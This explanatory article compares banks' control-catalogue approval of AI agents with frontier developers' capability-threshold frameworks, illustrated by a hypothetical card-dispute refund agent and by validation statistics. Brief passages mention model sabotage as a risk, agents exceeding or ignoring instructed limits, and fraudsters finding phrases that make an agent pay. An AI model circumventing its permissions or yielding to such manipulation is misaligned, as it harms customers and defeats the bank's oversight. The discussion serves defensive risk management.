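# Checklist-based deployment gates and capability-based risk assessment for AI systems

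## Two ways to decide whether an AI system may be deployed

Different industries have developed two procedures for deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to deploy. Banks and their regulators mostly use a fixed list of safeguards and check that each one is in place for the job the system will do. The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly measure what a model can do and strengthen its safeguards as its abilities grow. Both procedures can now apply to the same model, because a bank may well buy the model underlying its AI system from one of these companies.

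### The terms

A *deployment gate* is a point at which someone must approve a system, based on stated evidence, before it can go into use or wider use. Similarly, a restaurant may have to wait for a health inspector to approve its kitchen before it can open. A *control* is a measure to prevent, detect or limit a failure, such as the second signature a company requires on a large cheque or the till roll that lets a shopkeeper reconstruct the day's takings. A *control catalogue*, or checklist, is a fixed list of controls that the people responsible for a system must show are in place. The yearly roadworthiness test for cars also uses a fixed list. The mechanic checks the listed parts, such as brakes, lights and tyres, and a car can pass despite a fault in a part that is not on the list.

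*Capability* means what a model can do, whether or not anyone has asked it to. A *safeguard* is a protection that a developer applies to a model because of what it can do, such as a filter against misuse or tight security around the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy and run). A *capability threshold* is a stated level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Similarly, a pharmacy sells weak painkillers off the shelf but requires a prescription for those above a certain strength. That strength is the threshold, and the prescription is the safeguard. The requirement depends on the drug and applies even when the pharmacist has no reason to suspect the customer.

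*Validation* is checking whether a model performs as intended and where its limits lie. A cook who tests kitchen scales with known weights, and learns that they are accurate enough for a bag of flour but not for two grams of yeast, has validated the scales. Validation measures how well a model does its intended job, while a capability test often measures how far it can get with tasks it should not be given. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after controls or safeguards are in place, such as a careful driver's chance of injury even with a seat belt on.

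### A bank, a developer and a disputed payment

A hypothetical bank wants to use an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as producing text, to settle its customers' card disputes. When a customer complains that she never made a $240 purchase, the agent looks up the transaction, asks her and the merchant for evidence, decides who is right and, if she is, refunds her. The bank lets the agent refund up to $500 on its own and sends larger claims to an employee. The agent runs on a frontier model, one of the most capable models of the day, which the bank buys from a developer.

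The example is invented but close to a real case. PYMNTS's *BMO Turns to Agentic AI to Resolve Card Issues* (2026) describes a tool that the bank BMO announced on 6 November 2026 to help with its clients' credit card transaction issues. BMO's employees operate that tool, whereas the invented bank's system handles the smaller cases without an employee.

The bank asks whether its own use of the agent is under control: which accounts the agent can reach, what happens when it refunds the wrong person, who notices, and who can switch it off. The developer asks what the model could do for any user, because the bank is only one of many customers and another may want help breaking into a hospital's computers. The developer can learn almost nothing about what the model could do for other users from the bank's controls, even if those controls are excellent.

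### Where the two procedures come from

The bank procedure took its present shape on 4 April 2011 with the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), or SR 11-7, which the US central bank issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks. The OCC had already published guidance in May 2000 that dealt mainly with validation. In 2011 the two agencies widened the subject to how banks build and use models, who governs them, and who has the standing to force a change. They had in mind models that turn data into numbers, such as the value of a portfolio or the capital that a bank needs. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced that letter in April 2026, and its drafters left generative and agentic AI out of its scope. The card-dispute agent therefore falls outside the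 very guidance that shaped how banks think about it. Part of the gap closed on 4 November 2026, when the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) gave bank examiners a framework for such systems. ("Super Intelligence" is the OCC's name for AI, which it took over from an executive order of September 2026.)

The developers' procedure is much newer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework, a developer's public policy linking capability thresholds to safeguards. Anthropic called it the Responsible Scaling Policy, and *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, gives its date as 19 September 2023. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, eleven other companies had followed with similar frameworks by early 2026, and the frameworks served as a foundation for legislation in California, New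 York and the European Union.

### How they differ

| | Control catalogue (the bank) | Capability-based assessment (the developer) |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this use under control? | What could this model do in anyone's hands? |
| Unit assessed | One use: settling card disputes, with refunds up to $500 | One model, across all the uses that buyers may find for it |
| Harm in view | Financial loss; unfair treatment of customers | Catastrophe, such as help with a biological weapon |
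| What triggers scrutiny | A new use, or a material change to an old one | Evidence that a model is near or past a capability threshold |
| Who decides | Executives of the bank; supervisors examine the bank's practice | The developer's own leadership |

The two approaches differ most in what they assess. If the bank also uses the model in a tool that helps its staff draft letters, it will assess that tool separately from the dispute agent and be stricter with the agent, which moves money. The OCC (2026) similarly tells its examiners that a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions may carry more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. The developer covers both of the bank's uses with one assessment because they rely on the same model.

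A system can therefore pass either gate when it should fail the other. A mediocre model with the power to issue refunds could underpay thousands of customers without coming near a capability threshold, and a model that could help someone attack a power grid might settle card disputes correctly for years. The bank also cannot see what the developer's other customers are doing, and the developer has no particular reason to know that the refund limit is $500.

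Bank guidance on model risk focuses mainly on financial harm. In 2011, the Federal Reserve described the harms as financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to a bank's reputation. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced that guidance in April 2026, defines model risk more narrowly, as adverse financial consequences only. Unfair treatment of customers is handled separately, as a breach of the laws that apply to a bank whatever tools it uses. The law firm Morrison Foerster stresses in its summary of the OCC's framework, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations but can make it harder to explain an outcome or notice that the bank has broken a rule. The summary treats compliance as necessary at every stage from design to retirement.

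Developers focus on catastrophic risks, but they don't entirely agree on which ones. Williams and Freund report that the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by a model with extensive access to sensitive assets, and models that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic removed its references to cyber operations in that version. OpenAI has a formal threshold for the ability to carry out cyber operations, and in September 2026 it judged that a model had reached it.

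The kind of harm also affects how well anyone can measure the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards. If the bank's agent handles 10,000 disputes a month and gets 100 wrong, and staff reviewers catch 80 of those errors, 20 customers a month are still affected. The bank can count them, estimate the cost and decide whether 20 is too many. The developer has no comparable count of catastrophes, so it has to argue from test results and its beliefs about attackers. I think most of the difficulty with capability-based assessment comes from this lack of data.

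The two approaches also begin scrutiny at different times. A bank assesses a use before deployment and again when something material changes. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's list of factors to weigh includes how far the bank can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data are and how much the agent does unaided. A developer looks for signs of new abilities in a model. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model met the threshold because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This finding established the need for stronger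 safeguards before anyone had asked what a particular customer wanted Astra for.

In the card-dispute case, the bank might raise the refund limit from $500 to $5,000. This would be a material change for the bank, but it wouldn't affect the developer's assessment of the model. If the next version of the model is far better at hacking but no better at reading receipts, the developer has a lot to reassess. The bank must also review its system, but only because it is replacing a component.

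The organisation that wants to go ahead largely controls both gates. The OCC suggests that a bank name accountable executives and give someone the authority to approve or refuse at each important stage. Its examiners review how the bank runs the process and do not license each agent. Tolomia (2026) reported in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* that routine examinations now include detailed questions about AI governance, vendors and kill switches. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with the policy. According to a commenter in the forum discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, under an earlier version that officer and the chief executive approved the judgment that a model did not need stronger safeguards. The board becomes involved when the company justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its model adds little risk to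 what competitors' models already pose.

### Two ideal types

Both descriptions are ideal types, simplified for comparison, and no real organisation quite matches either. Banks do not apply every control to every model. Under the 2026 guidance, a bank grades a model by its materiality, which depends on the model's purpose and how much of the business relies on its output. For an immaterial model, the Federal Reserve accepts that the bank may do little more than keep it on record and monitor whether it becomes material. The OCC likewise ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure. Its framework resembles a checklist, with sixteen components in six groups, but the OCC calls its considerations illustrative and sets no pass mark.

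Developers also use many lists. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out protections by stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff start to use a model, and defences against misuse after public release. Anthropic's standing protections against chemical and biological misuse include access controls, security controls and classifiers that screen for dangerous content. Its policy also provides for an anonymous channel through which staff can report violations and a yearly outside review of whether the company followed its own procedures. The current text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* presents its thresholds in a table organised by ability. OpenAI has also begun to borrow from older industries, with guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

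Despite this overlap, a bank grades a system by what it permits the system to do and what would follow from an error, while a developer grades a model by what it is able to do. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that was far enough below the capability thresholds, or one that had passed a threshold if the required safeguards were in place and a further test had confirmed that they were sufficient. The customer's purpose is not part of that rule. A bank can make a very capable model acceptable by giving it very little to do, and can remove its power to issue refunds if the bank has doubts. A developer can turn away some customers and block some requests, but its customers decide what to use the model for.

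## How a control catalogue takes a system to approval

The procedure starts with an inventory, because a bank cannot limit what its agents may do until it knows which agents it has. Staff then give each system a risk grade, choose controls to suit the grade and collect evidence that the controls work. If a system cannot meet a control, somebody has to refuse the system or grant an exception. An executive then approves the system or sends it back, and auditors later recheck the controls.

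### The inventory

The inventory lists every AI system in the bank and its owner. The entry for the card-dispute agent might name the head of card services as its owner and record the model it runs on, the data it can read and its $500 refund limit. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may also record what a system is not designed to do, who may start it and what should lead the bank to suspend it. The exclusions are useful because employees can notice a breach without understanding the model. If the entry says the agent does not handle business accounts, any employee who sees it refund a plumbing firm knows that something has gone wrong.

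If nobody registers a system, it goes through none of the later steps. It may be something small, such as a chatbot subscription that a branch manager bought on a company card and uses to answer complaints.

### The risk tier

A *risk tier* is a grade that determines how much scrutiny a system gets. In an illustrative method in its November 2026 examiner framework, the OCC suggests that a bank grade a system by what would happen if it failed, how much authority the bank has given it (the OCC calls this "transfer of agency") and how closely people oversee it. The grade need not depend on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple payment agent may be riskier than a sophisticated drafting model.

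A forty-line script that moves idle balances from current accounts into savings accounts every night is not intelligent, but one wrong rule can misdirect thousands of payments before the branches open. By contrast, an employee who asks the drafting model for a memo can catch its mistakes before using it.

There is also a practical case for the OCC's choice. A bank's staff can read an agent's permissions to find out what it can access and how much it can pay. They would struggle to rate the sophistication of a model bought from a vendor, and would have to redo the rating whenever the vendor released a new version, even if the agent's job had not changed.

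Grading an agent by its permissions is weak where sophistication changes the consequences. A more capable agent may find a way to do something its designers thought its permissions ruled out, and employees may check a fluent draft less carefully than a clumsy one. The OCC leaves some room for this. Morrison Foerster's list of its grading factors includes how well the bank can explain the system's decisions and how far other systems depend on it. But a bank that grades an agent by its permissions still depends on those permissions working.

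The invented bank grades each of the OCC's three factors from 1 to 3, with 3 the riskiest. The dispute agent gets 2 for consequences, because a wrong decision usually costs someone $500 at most and the bank can usually correct it. It gets 3 for authority, because it pays out without asking anyone, and 2 for oversight, because employees check only some of its decisions. The bank sets the tier by the highest grade, so the agent goes in the top tier. The average grade, 2.3, would put it in the middle tier, but the agent could repeat a $500 mistake 10,000 times a month, which would cost $5 million. The tool that drafts letters with the same model gets 1 for all three factors, because an employee reads every letter before it goes out. If an employee approved every refund, the agent's grade for authority would fall to 2 and the bank could move it to the middle tier.

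Any tier groups different kinds of systems together. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research centre at the London School of Economics, gives the example of credit ratings in the early 2000s. For a time, investors and regulators treated everything rated AAA as low risk, whether it was a sound company's debt or a slice of a bundle made from other bundles of risky loans. A bank makes a smaller version of this mistake if it puts its dispute agent and its trading software in one tier and gives them the same controls. It would do better to use the tier to decide how strict the controls are, and to choose the controls according to how each system could fail.

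### Where the controls come from

The OCC's framework, one of several published catalogues that banks can draw on, groups its components into six "pillars". *Purpose* covers what a system may do, and *risk* covers the consequences if its output is unfit for the job. *Control*, the largest pillar, covers human review, data governance, privacy, legal compliance, cybersecurity and model risk management, which includes validation. *Oversight* covers who watches the system and who is accountable for it. *Resilience* covers how the bank stops a failing system and operates without it, and *assurance* covers the evidence that the controls continue to work.

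The OCC distinguishes two kinds of human review. With a human *in* the loop, an employee approves each refund before the money moves. With a human *on* the loop, the agent issues refunds while an employee monitors it and has the authority and practical ability to step in. The first is safer but expensive. Reviewing 10,000 disputes a month at five minutes each takes about 833 hours, or a little over five full-time staff. Morrison Foerster lists the volume of decisions, along with their consequences and reversibility, among the factors a bank may weigh when choosing between the two.

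State agencies, rather than the OCC, supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published its own examiner guide in September 2026. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes it as a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The guide could reach far more banks than the OCC's, though the OCC supervises many of the largest.

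The longest catalogue is the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, with 230 control objectives. The US Treasury released it on 19 February 2026, according to ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026). The financial industry largely developed it. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* attributes it to the Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms. Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* quotes the partnership behind the framework, which calls it "industry-led" and says more than 100 financial institutions contributed.

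A control objective states what a control should achieve and leaves the method to the bank. For example, an objective might be that only authorised staff can change an agent's instructions, which a bank could meet with a password, a second approver or both. The 230 objectives adapt a voluntary framework for all industries that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, issued in January 2023. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* explains that a bank first fills in a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI. The catalogue sorts its objectives by stage of adoption, so a bank that is only trying out a drafting tool does not have to start with all 230.

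ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, applies to organisations of any kind. Its Annex A lists 38 controls under nine headings, such as data, suppliers and the effects of AI systems on people. The organisation must state in writing which controls it applies and justify leaving out the rest. An accredited auditor can then certify that the organisation manages AI as the standard requires. The certificate does not cover any particular agent, so a certified bank would still have to decide whether its dispute agent was ready. These catalogues also overlap. KPMG lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the references for the Treasury's framework, along with SR 11-7 and the EU's AI Act.

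### Advice and obligation

None of these four catalogues has the force of law, though banks are still bound by their ordinary legal duties. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against its framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The state guide contains material that examiners may use. ZwillGen classes the Treasury's framework as "soft law", which creates no new legal duty but may well become a reference point in examinations and contract negotiations. ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary unless a contract or a law requires it, as when a large customer refuses to buy from uncertified suppliers.

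People disagree about how much the advice affects what banks do. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, reports that banks typically comply closely with such guidance although it is not legally binding. Banks have an obvious reason to comply, because the people who inspect them have the list.

Federal supervisors, however, have been moving the other way. In *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), its version of the April 2026 guidance on model risk, the OCC promises not to criticise a bank for failing to comply with that guidance. In August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation also set new standards for when examiners may issue warnings. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that the agencies want examiners to concentrate on material financial risks rather than on process and documentation. Since much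 of a catalogue is process and documentation, a bank may reasonably conclude that a missing form will now have less serious consequences.

The bank may need the form regardless of what an examiner would ask. If a customer sues over a refused refund, the bank's lawyers will want to know who approved the agent and on what evidence. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and warns that standard insurance policies leave large gaps in cover.

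### Evidence that a control works

A control is *well designed* if it would prevent or catch the failure when people and software carry it out as planned. It *operates* if they do carry it out that way. A bank needs both, with separate evidence for each.

Suppose the bank sets its limit at $500 per refund. A customer disputes a $900 purchase, and the agent settles the dispute with two refunds of $450. The limit worked as designed, but the customer has $900 that no employee approved. The bank can correct this design fault by applying the limit to the whole dispute. Now suppose the limit is right and larger claims do go to an employee, but he approves 400 of them in an hour. Nine seconds per claim is too little time to read what the merchant sent, so he hardly reviews the claims even though the control is well designed.

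A policy document or a system diagram can show how the bank designed a control, but the bank needs records of what happened to show that the control operates. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* makes a similar point about the Treasury's 230 objectives, many of which correspond to specific system behaviour, named owners and evidence that should withstand an audit. Shankar S goes further in his reply to a consultation on AI by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. He argues that a bank should be able to "show, rather than assert" that its governance was working at the moment when an AI system made a decision. For the dispute agent, this would mean a record for each refund of the limit then in force and any employee who reviewed it.

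The invented bank chooses eight controls for its agent and runs a trial before it lets the agent pay anyone unaided.

| Control | Evidence of design | Evidence of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits | The agent's permissions, which cover card transactions and refunds only | Testers try 50 times to make it open loan or payroll records, and fail each time |
| Refund limit | A rule in the payment system that blocks refunds above $500 per dispute | Every larger refund in the trial carries an employee's approval |
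| Human review | A rule that staff recheck all refused claims and a sample of refunds | Time spent per case, decisions overturned, and how many of 40 planted errors the reviewers caught |
| Validation | A test plan from staff who did not build the agent | Their report on its errors, by type of dispute |
| Legal deadlines | A due date on every case | A list of late cases, with the reason for each |
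| Decision log | A list of what the agent must record | An auditor reconstructs 60 decisions from the log alone |
| Off switch and fallback | Written instructions, with a named person on every shift | A drill: minutes taken to stop the agent, and hours for staff to clear the queue by hand |
| Vendor changes | A contract term that requires 30 days' notice of a new model version | The notices received, and the results of the retest after each one |

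Two of these controls are easy to get wrong. The refund limit belongs in the payment system because the agent might not follow an instruction to stay within it. The bank plants errors because a reviewer who overturns nothing may have seen only good decisions or may not be checking them. If the reviewers find 36 of the 40 planted errors, the bank can estimate that review catches roughly 90% of similar errors.

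The size of a sample limits what it can establish. If a control fails in one case out of twenty, an auditor who picks 25 cases at random has a 28% chance of seeing no failure. With 60 cases, the chance falls below 5%. But if the control fails once in a thousand cases, a sample of 60 will miss the problem 94% of the time, and at 10,000 disputes a month that failure rate affects about ten customers. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's component on monitoring covers rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. The bank doesn't need to sample for some controls, because a database query can find every unapproved refund above $500 as easily in 10,000 disputes as in 60. A query can't check a judgment, such as whether the agent weighed a merchant's evidence fairly, so staff time is better spent reviewing those.

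Before launch, a bank has little evidence of how the agent's controls work in operation, and it can solve this with two gates. At the first, the bank reviews the evidence of how the controls are designed and admits the agent to a trial in which an employee approves every refund. At the second, it uses the trial records to decide whether the agent may pay refunds on its own.

### Exceptions, sign-off and audit

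Few systems meet every control. Suppose the developer will not promise 30 days' notice before it releases a new version of its model. The bank can look for another vendor, or it can grant an exception and add a *compensating control*, which reduces the same risk in another way. It might run 300 settled disputes through the agent every night and compare the answers with earlier ones. If more than three change, employees go back to approving refunds until someone finds out why.

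Bank supervisors accept this method for conventional models. FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* explains that, under the April 2026 guidance, a bank should generally validate a model before first use but may use it sooner if it has an urgent business need and suitable compensating controls. An exception can become permanent if nobody has to think about it again, so it helps to give each one an owner and an expiry date. It also helps to report exceptions together, as the OCC suggests for material uses of AI. One exception for a vendor's short notice may be tolerable, but if twelve systems have the same exception for the same vendor, a single bad update could affect them all at once.

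The executive who signs accepts the residual risk as well as the list of controls. In the card-dispute example from the previous section, errors that reviewers missed still harmed 20 customers a month. The approval should state that figure, because a reader who sees only "all controls in place" could think it was zero. The bank should also get the view of someone who does not gain from the launch. The head of card services is the right person to own the agent because she may have promised savings from it, but for the same reason she should not be its only judge.

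After approval, internal auditors repeat some of the tests on cases they choose themselves. They need not examine everything with equal care. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) proposes three levels of work for bank supervisors: automated monitoring for checklist items and required documents, continuous monitoring that draws on the bank's own reports and audits, and full examinations for the higher risks. A bank's auditors could divide their time similarly. Software could check every night that the agent's permissions have not changed, and people could spend a week each year reading its refusals. Auditors who work only from the control list, however carefully, will not discover that it is out of date.

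### What catalogues do well

A good catalogue includes known failures that a project team might overlook. The people who build a dispute agent will think about wrong refunds, but they may not think about how long the bank keeps the receipts that customers upload, or who will answer those customers if the developer's service goes down for a day. Other companies have already dealt with problems like these, and a list lets the team learn from their experience with little effort. It is harder to say whether the newest lists reduce failures, because banks have had the Treasury's framework for less than ten months.

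Catalogues also make systems easier to compare. The Treasury released a lexicon of AI terms along with its framework because inconsistent terminology had caused confusion, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*. If two banks mean different things by "human review", an examiner learns little from knowing that both have it. The Systemic Risk Centre credits the fixed structure of bank examinations with discipline, consistency and quality control, and notes that it makes it hard to cut corners. The same structure also makes it hard for examiners to give small problems less attention than big ones.

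Responsibility is also clearer because it is assigned before an incident. If complaints about refused refunds double in a week, staff can find the owner's name in the inventory and the name of the person on shift who can stop the agent in the off-switch instructions.

Finally, people who are not AI experts can do much of the work. This matters most for small banks, which may not employ any. *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026) presents the Treasury's publications as useful to them, and *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Program Risk Assessment (Streamlined)* (Compliance Alliance, 2026) offers a condensed form for smaller and less complex institutions. A compliance officer without technical training can check whether an employee approved each large refund, time the shutdown drill and notice that an exception expired in June. She can also confirm that the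 file contains a validation report by someone who did not build the agent, but the bank needs someone who understands models to judge whether the report is right.

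## How banks validate models, and what happens when the model is opaque

Reviewers of a bank's validation report probably use methods from SR 11-7. These methods suit models whose predictions the bank can later compare with outcomes, such as credit scores and estimates of trading losses. They are harder to apply to an *opaque* model, one whose outputs a reviewer cannot trace to reasons, and harder still to apply to an agent that reads letters and pays refunds.

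### What supervisors asked for in 2011

The Federal Reserve defined a model as a method that applies theories and assumptions to data to produce quantitative estimates, such as a formula that predicts a borrower's chance of default. A model can do harm because it contains an error or because people use it for a purpose it does not suit. For example, a formula fitted to salaried employees may work badly for farmers, whose income arrives once a year, even if it contains no errors.

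Validation had three core elements. The first, *conceptual soundness*, concerns the model's design. For the default formula, a validator reads the developers' documents, asks why they chose these variables, and checks whether the borrowers in their data resemble the bank's own. She also runs a sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs slightly to see whether the output moves by a reasonable amount. If an extra $100 of annual income doubles an applicant's predicted chance of default, the model is unstable. Changing several inputs together can expose interactions that single changes miss, and testing extreme values shows where the model stops working.

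*Ongoing monitoring* begins when the bank starts using the model. Staff check that the data still arrive correctly, that nobody has altered the code without approval, and that customers have not changed in ways the developers did not expect. They also track overrides, cases in which an employee rejects the model's answer. If loan officers often overrule the formula and their decisions turn out better, the formula probably needs rebuilding. Staff also benchmark the model by comparing it with another model or data source. The Federal Reserve warned that a close match could give a bank a "false degree of comfort". For example, two formulas fitted to the same ten prosperous years may agree and both fail in a recession.

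*Outcomes analysis* compares predictions with results. If the formula gave each of 2,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default, about 60 of them should default. If 110 do, the predictions were too low, however sensible the design looked. *Back-testing* is a form of outcomes analysis that uses results from a period the developers did not use to build the model.

All of this depends on *effective challenge*, critical review by people who can get a model changed. The Federal Reserve said that it takes incentives, competence and influence. A validator may lack the incentive to challenge a model because their bonus depends on its launch, or lack the competence because they cannot follow the mathematics. Even a validator with both may lack influence if nobody has to act on their reports. The 2011 guidance therefore suggested judging influence by cases in which a bank changed a model, or its use of one,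 because of what validators found.

### What changed in April 2026

SR 26-2 is 12 pages long, down from 21 in the guidance it replaced. The agencies changed a good deal, but they kept effective challenge and the three elements of validation, and they still apply the same principles to models that banks buy from vendors.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods, including some that rely on expert judgment | Complex quantitative methods, but not simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
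| Which banks | All that the agencies supervise, in proportion to size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| How often to review | At least once a year | Depends on the model, its purpose and how often it changes |
| Who validates | Generally people with no part in building or using the model | People independent enough to be objective; the rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
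| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |

Materiality appeared in the 2011 text, but the whole approach is now based on it. The Federal Reserve treats it separately from a model's *inherent risk*, which rises with complexity and poor data. Suppose a bank prices $8 billion of mortgages with a simple formula and uses a neural network to choose who receives a marketing email. The network has more inherent risk, but the formula is far more material and deserves more of the validators' time. The bank would have to reassess how material the network is if it later used the marketing scores to decide who gets a loan offer.

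The guidance may also be relevant to a bank below the $30 billion figure if it relies heavily on complex models or does business that community banks traditionally do not. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, even for larger banks, but in a footnote the agencies keep the power to act against violations of law and unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. Skipping a validation therefore breaks no rule, but a bank may still face action if the unvalidated model leads it to lend recklessly.

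Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, which the Federal Reserve describes as "novel and rapidly evolving", and so leaves out the dispute agent. The guidance still covers other AI, such as a bank's machine-learning credit model. A bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for excluded tools. Oddly, the exclusion of fixed rules also leaves out the forty-line script that moves customers' balances every night, although the OCC's November framework for examiners treats such simple systems as potentially risky.

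The agencies did not present the exclusion as final. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), they said they planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". In July, the consulting firm CRA still described that request as planned in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). Meanwhile, the OCC had withdrawn its examination booklet on model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring, so examiners had less written guidance to work from, even for conventional models.

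### One outcomes test, with numbers

A bank's *value-at-risk* is a loss that it expects to exceed on only a small share of days. If the 99% value-at-risk for tomorrow is $10 million, the bank's model estimates a 1% chance of a larger loss. Over 250 trading days, or about a year, losses should exceed the value-at-risk on about 2.5 days if the model is correct. Supervisors call each such day an *exception*.

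The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, a chapter of the international standards for bank capital, sorts models into three zones by the number of exceptions in 250 days. A model with up to four exceptions is in the green zone, and a multiplier in the bank's capital calculation stays at 1.5. Five to nine exceptions put the model in the amber zone, where the multiplier rises to between 1.70 and 1.92. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the multiplier is 2.00 and the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use the model. The bank has to explain every exception, and a day with missing data counts as one.

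The bank counts exceptions twice, once with its actual results and once with the results it would have had by holding the previous evening's positions all day. The higher count determines the zone. Otherwise, fee income could hide a bad model, because a day's fees may turn a trading loss of $12 million into a reported loss of $9 million.

It may seem strict enough to fail any model with more than three exceptions, but luck makes this unfair. If each day has an independent 1% chance of an exception, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions in 250 days is

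C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250 − *k*),

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. The chance of no exceptions is 0.99^250, or 8.1%. The chances of one, two, three and four are 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. These add up to 89.2%, so a correct model leaves the green zone in 10.8% of years. Among twenty banks with correct models, about two would do so every year through bad luck. A single bank would have a 43% chance of at least one such year in five.

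Now suppose the model's true coverage is 98%. It then understates the risk, because losses exceed its figure twice as often as they should. The following table is based on probabilities in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

| True coverage | Expected exceptions | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
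| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The test catches a very bad model almost every time, but it passes a model with twice the proper rate of exceptions in 44% of years. Moving the boundary reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If supervisors failed models at seven exceptions, they would reject a correct model only 1.4% of the time but accept one with 97% coverage 37.5% of the time. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision therefore rejected a single cut-off and uses an amber range, in which the supervisor should invite the bank to supply more information about its model.

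More data would help. With four years of results and a cut-off of fifteen exceptions, a correct model would fail about 8% of the time and a model with 98% coverage would pass about 10% of the time. But the bank would have to wait four years for those results, and by then its traders would probably be trading different products.

The count also doesn't reflect the size or timing of losses. A loss of $11 million and one of $400 million each count as one exception. Four exceptions in one week leave a model in the green zone, although they suggest that it reacts too slowly when markets become turbulent. In 2011 the Federal Reserve advised banks to check for such clusters and to test percentiles other than the 99th.

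### When nothing has gone wrong yet

A value-at-risk model is expected to have some exceptions, which the bank can count. For many other failures, the acceptable number is zero and the tests find none. Suppose the bank runs *n* independent test disputes and the dispute agent never pays a refund into a stranger's account. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

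After 300 clean tests, the limit is 1%, which at 10,000 disputes a month is consistent with up to 100 misdirected refunds a month. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean tests, equal to three months of the bank's disputes. A single failure in *n* tests raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*. The rule also applies to value-at-risk. After a whole year without an exception, the upper limit is still 1.2%, so the record cannot establish that the model covers 99% of days.

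Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining the results of such trials, recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The first question matters just as much for the dispute agent, because a test in which a refund goes to the wrong account counts as a success if nobody checks the account number.

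The rule also applies within subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for age and sex groups in drug trials. If 3,000 disputes produce no failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1% overall. If only 60 of them came from customers who wrote in Spanish, the limit for those customers is 5%. The agent may fail them less often than that, but the bank has too few cases to rule out a 5% rate.

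Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If one airline goes bankrupt and 300 passengers dispute their tickets, those disputes are closer to one test than to 300. Fraudsters also learn, and one who discovers a phrase that makes the agent pay will use it again and may sell it to others. The failure rate then has little to do with the one measured in the trial.

### Checking a model that nobody can read

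A model can be opaque because it is complex. A modern credit model may add up the results of several hundred decision trees, and a validator could read every tree without learning why a particular applicant was turned down. A model can also be opaque because a vendor keeps the formula secret, even if the formula is simple. The dispute agent's model is opaque for both reasons.

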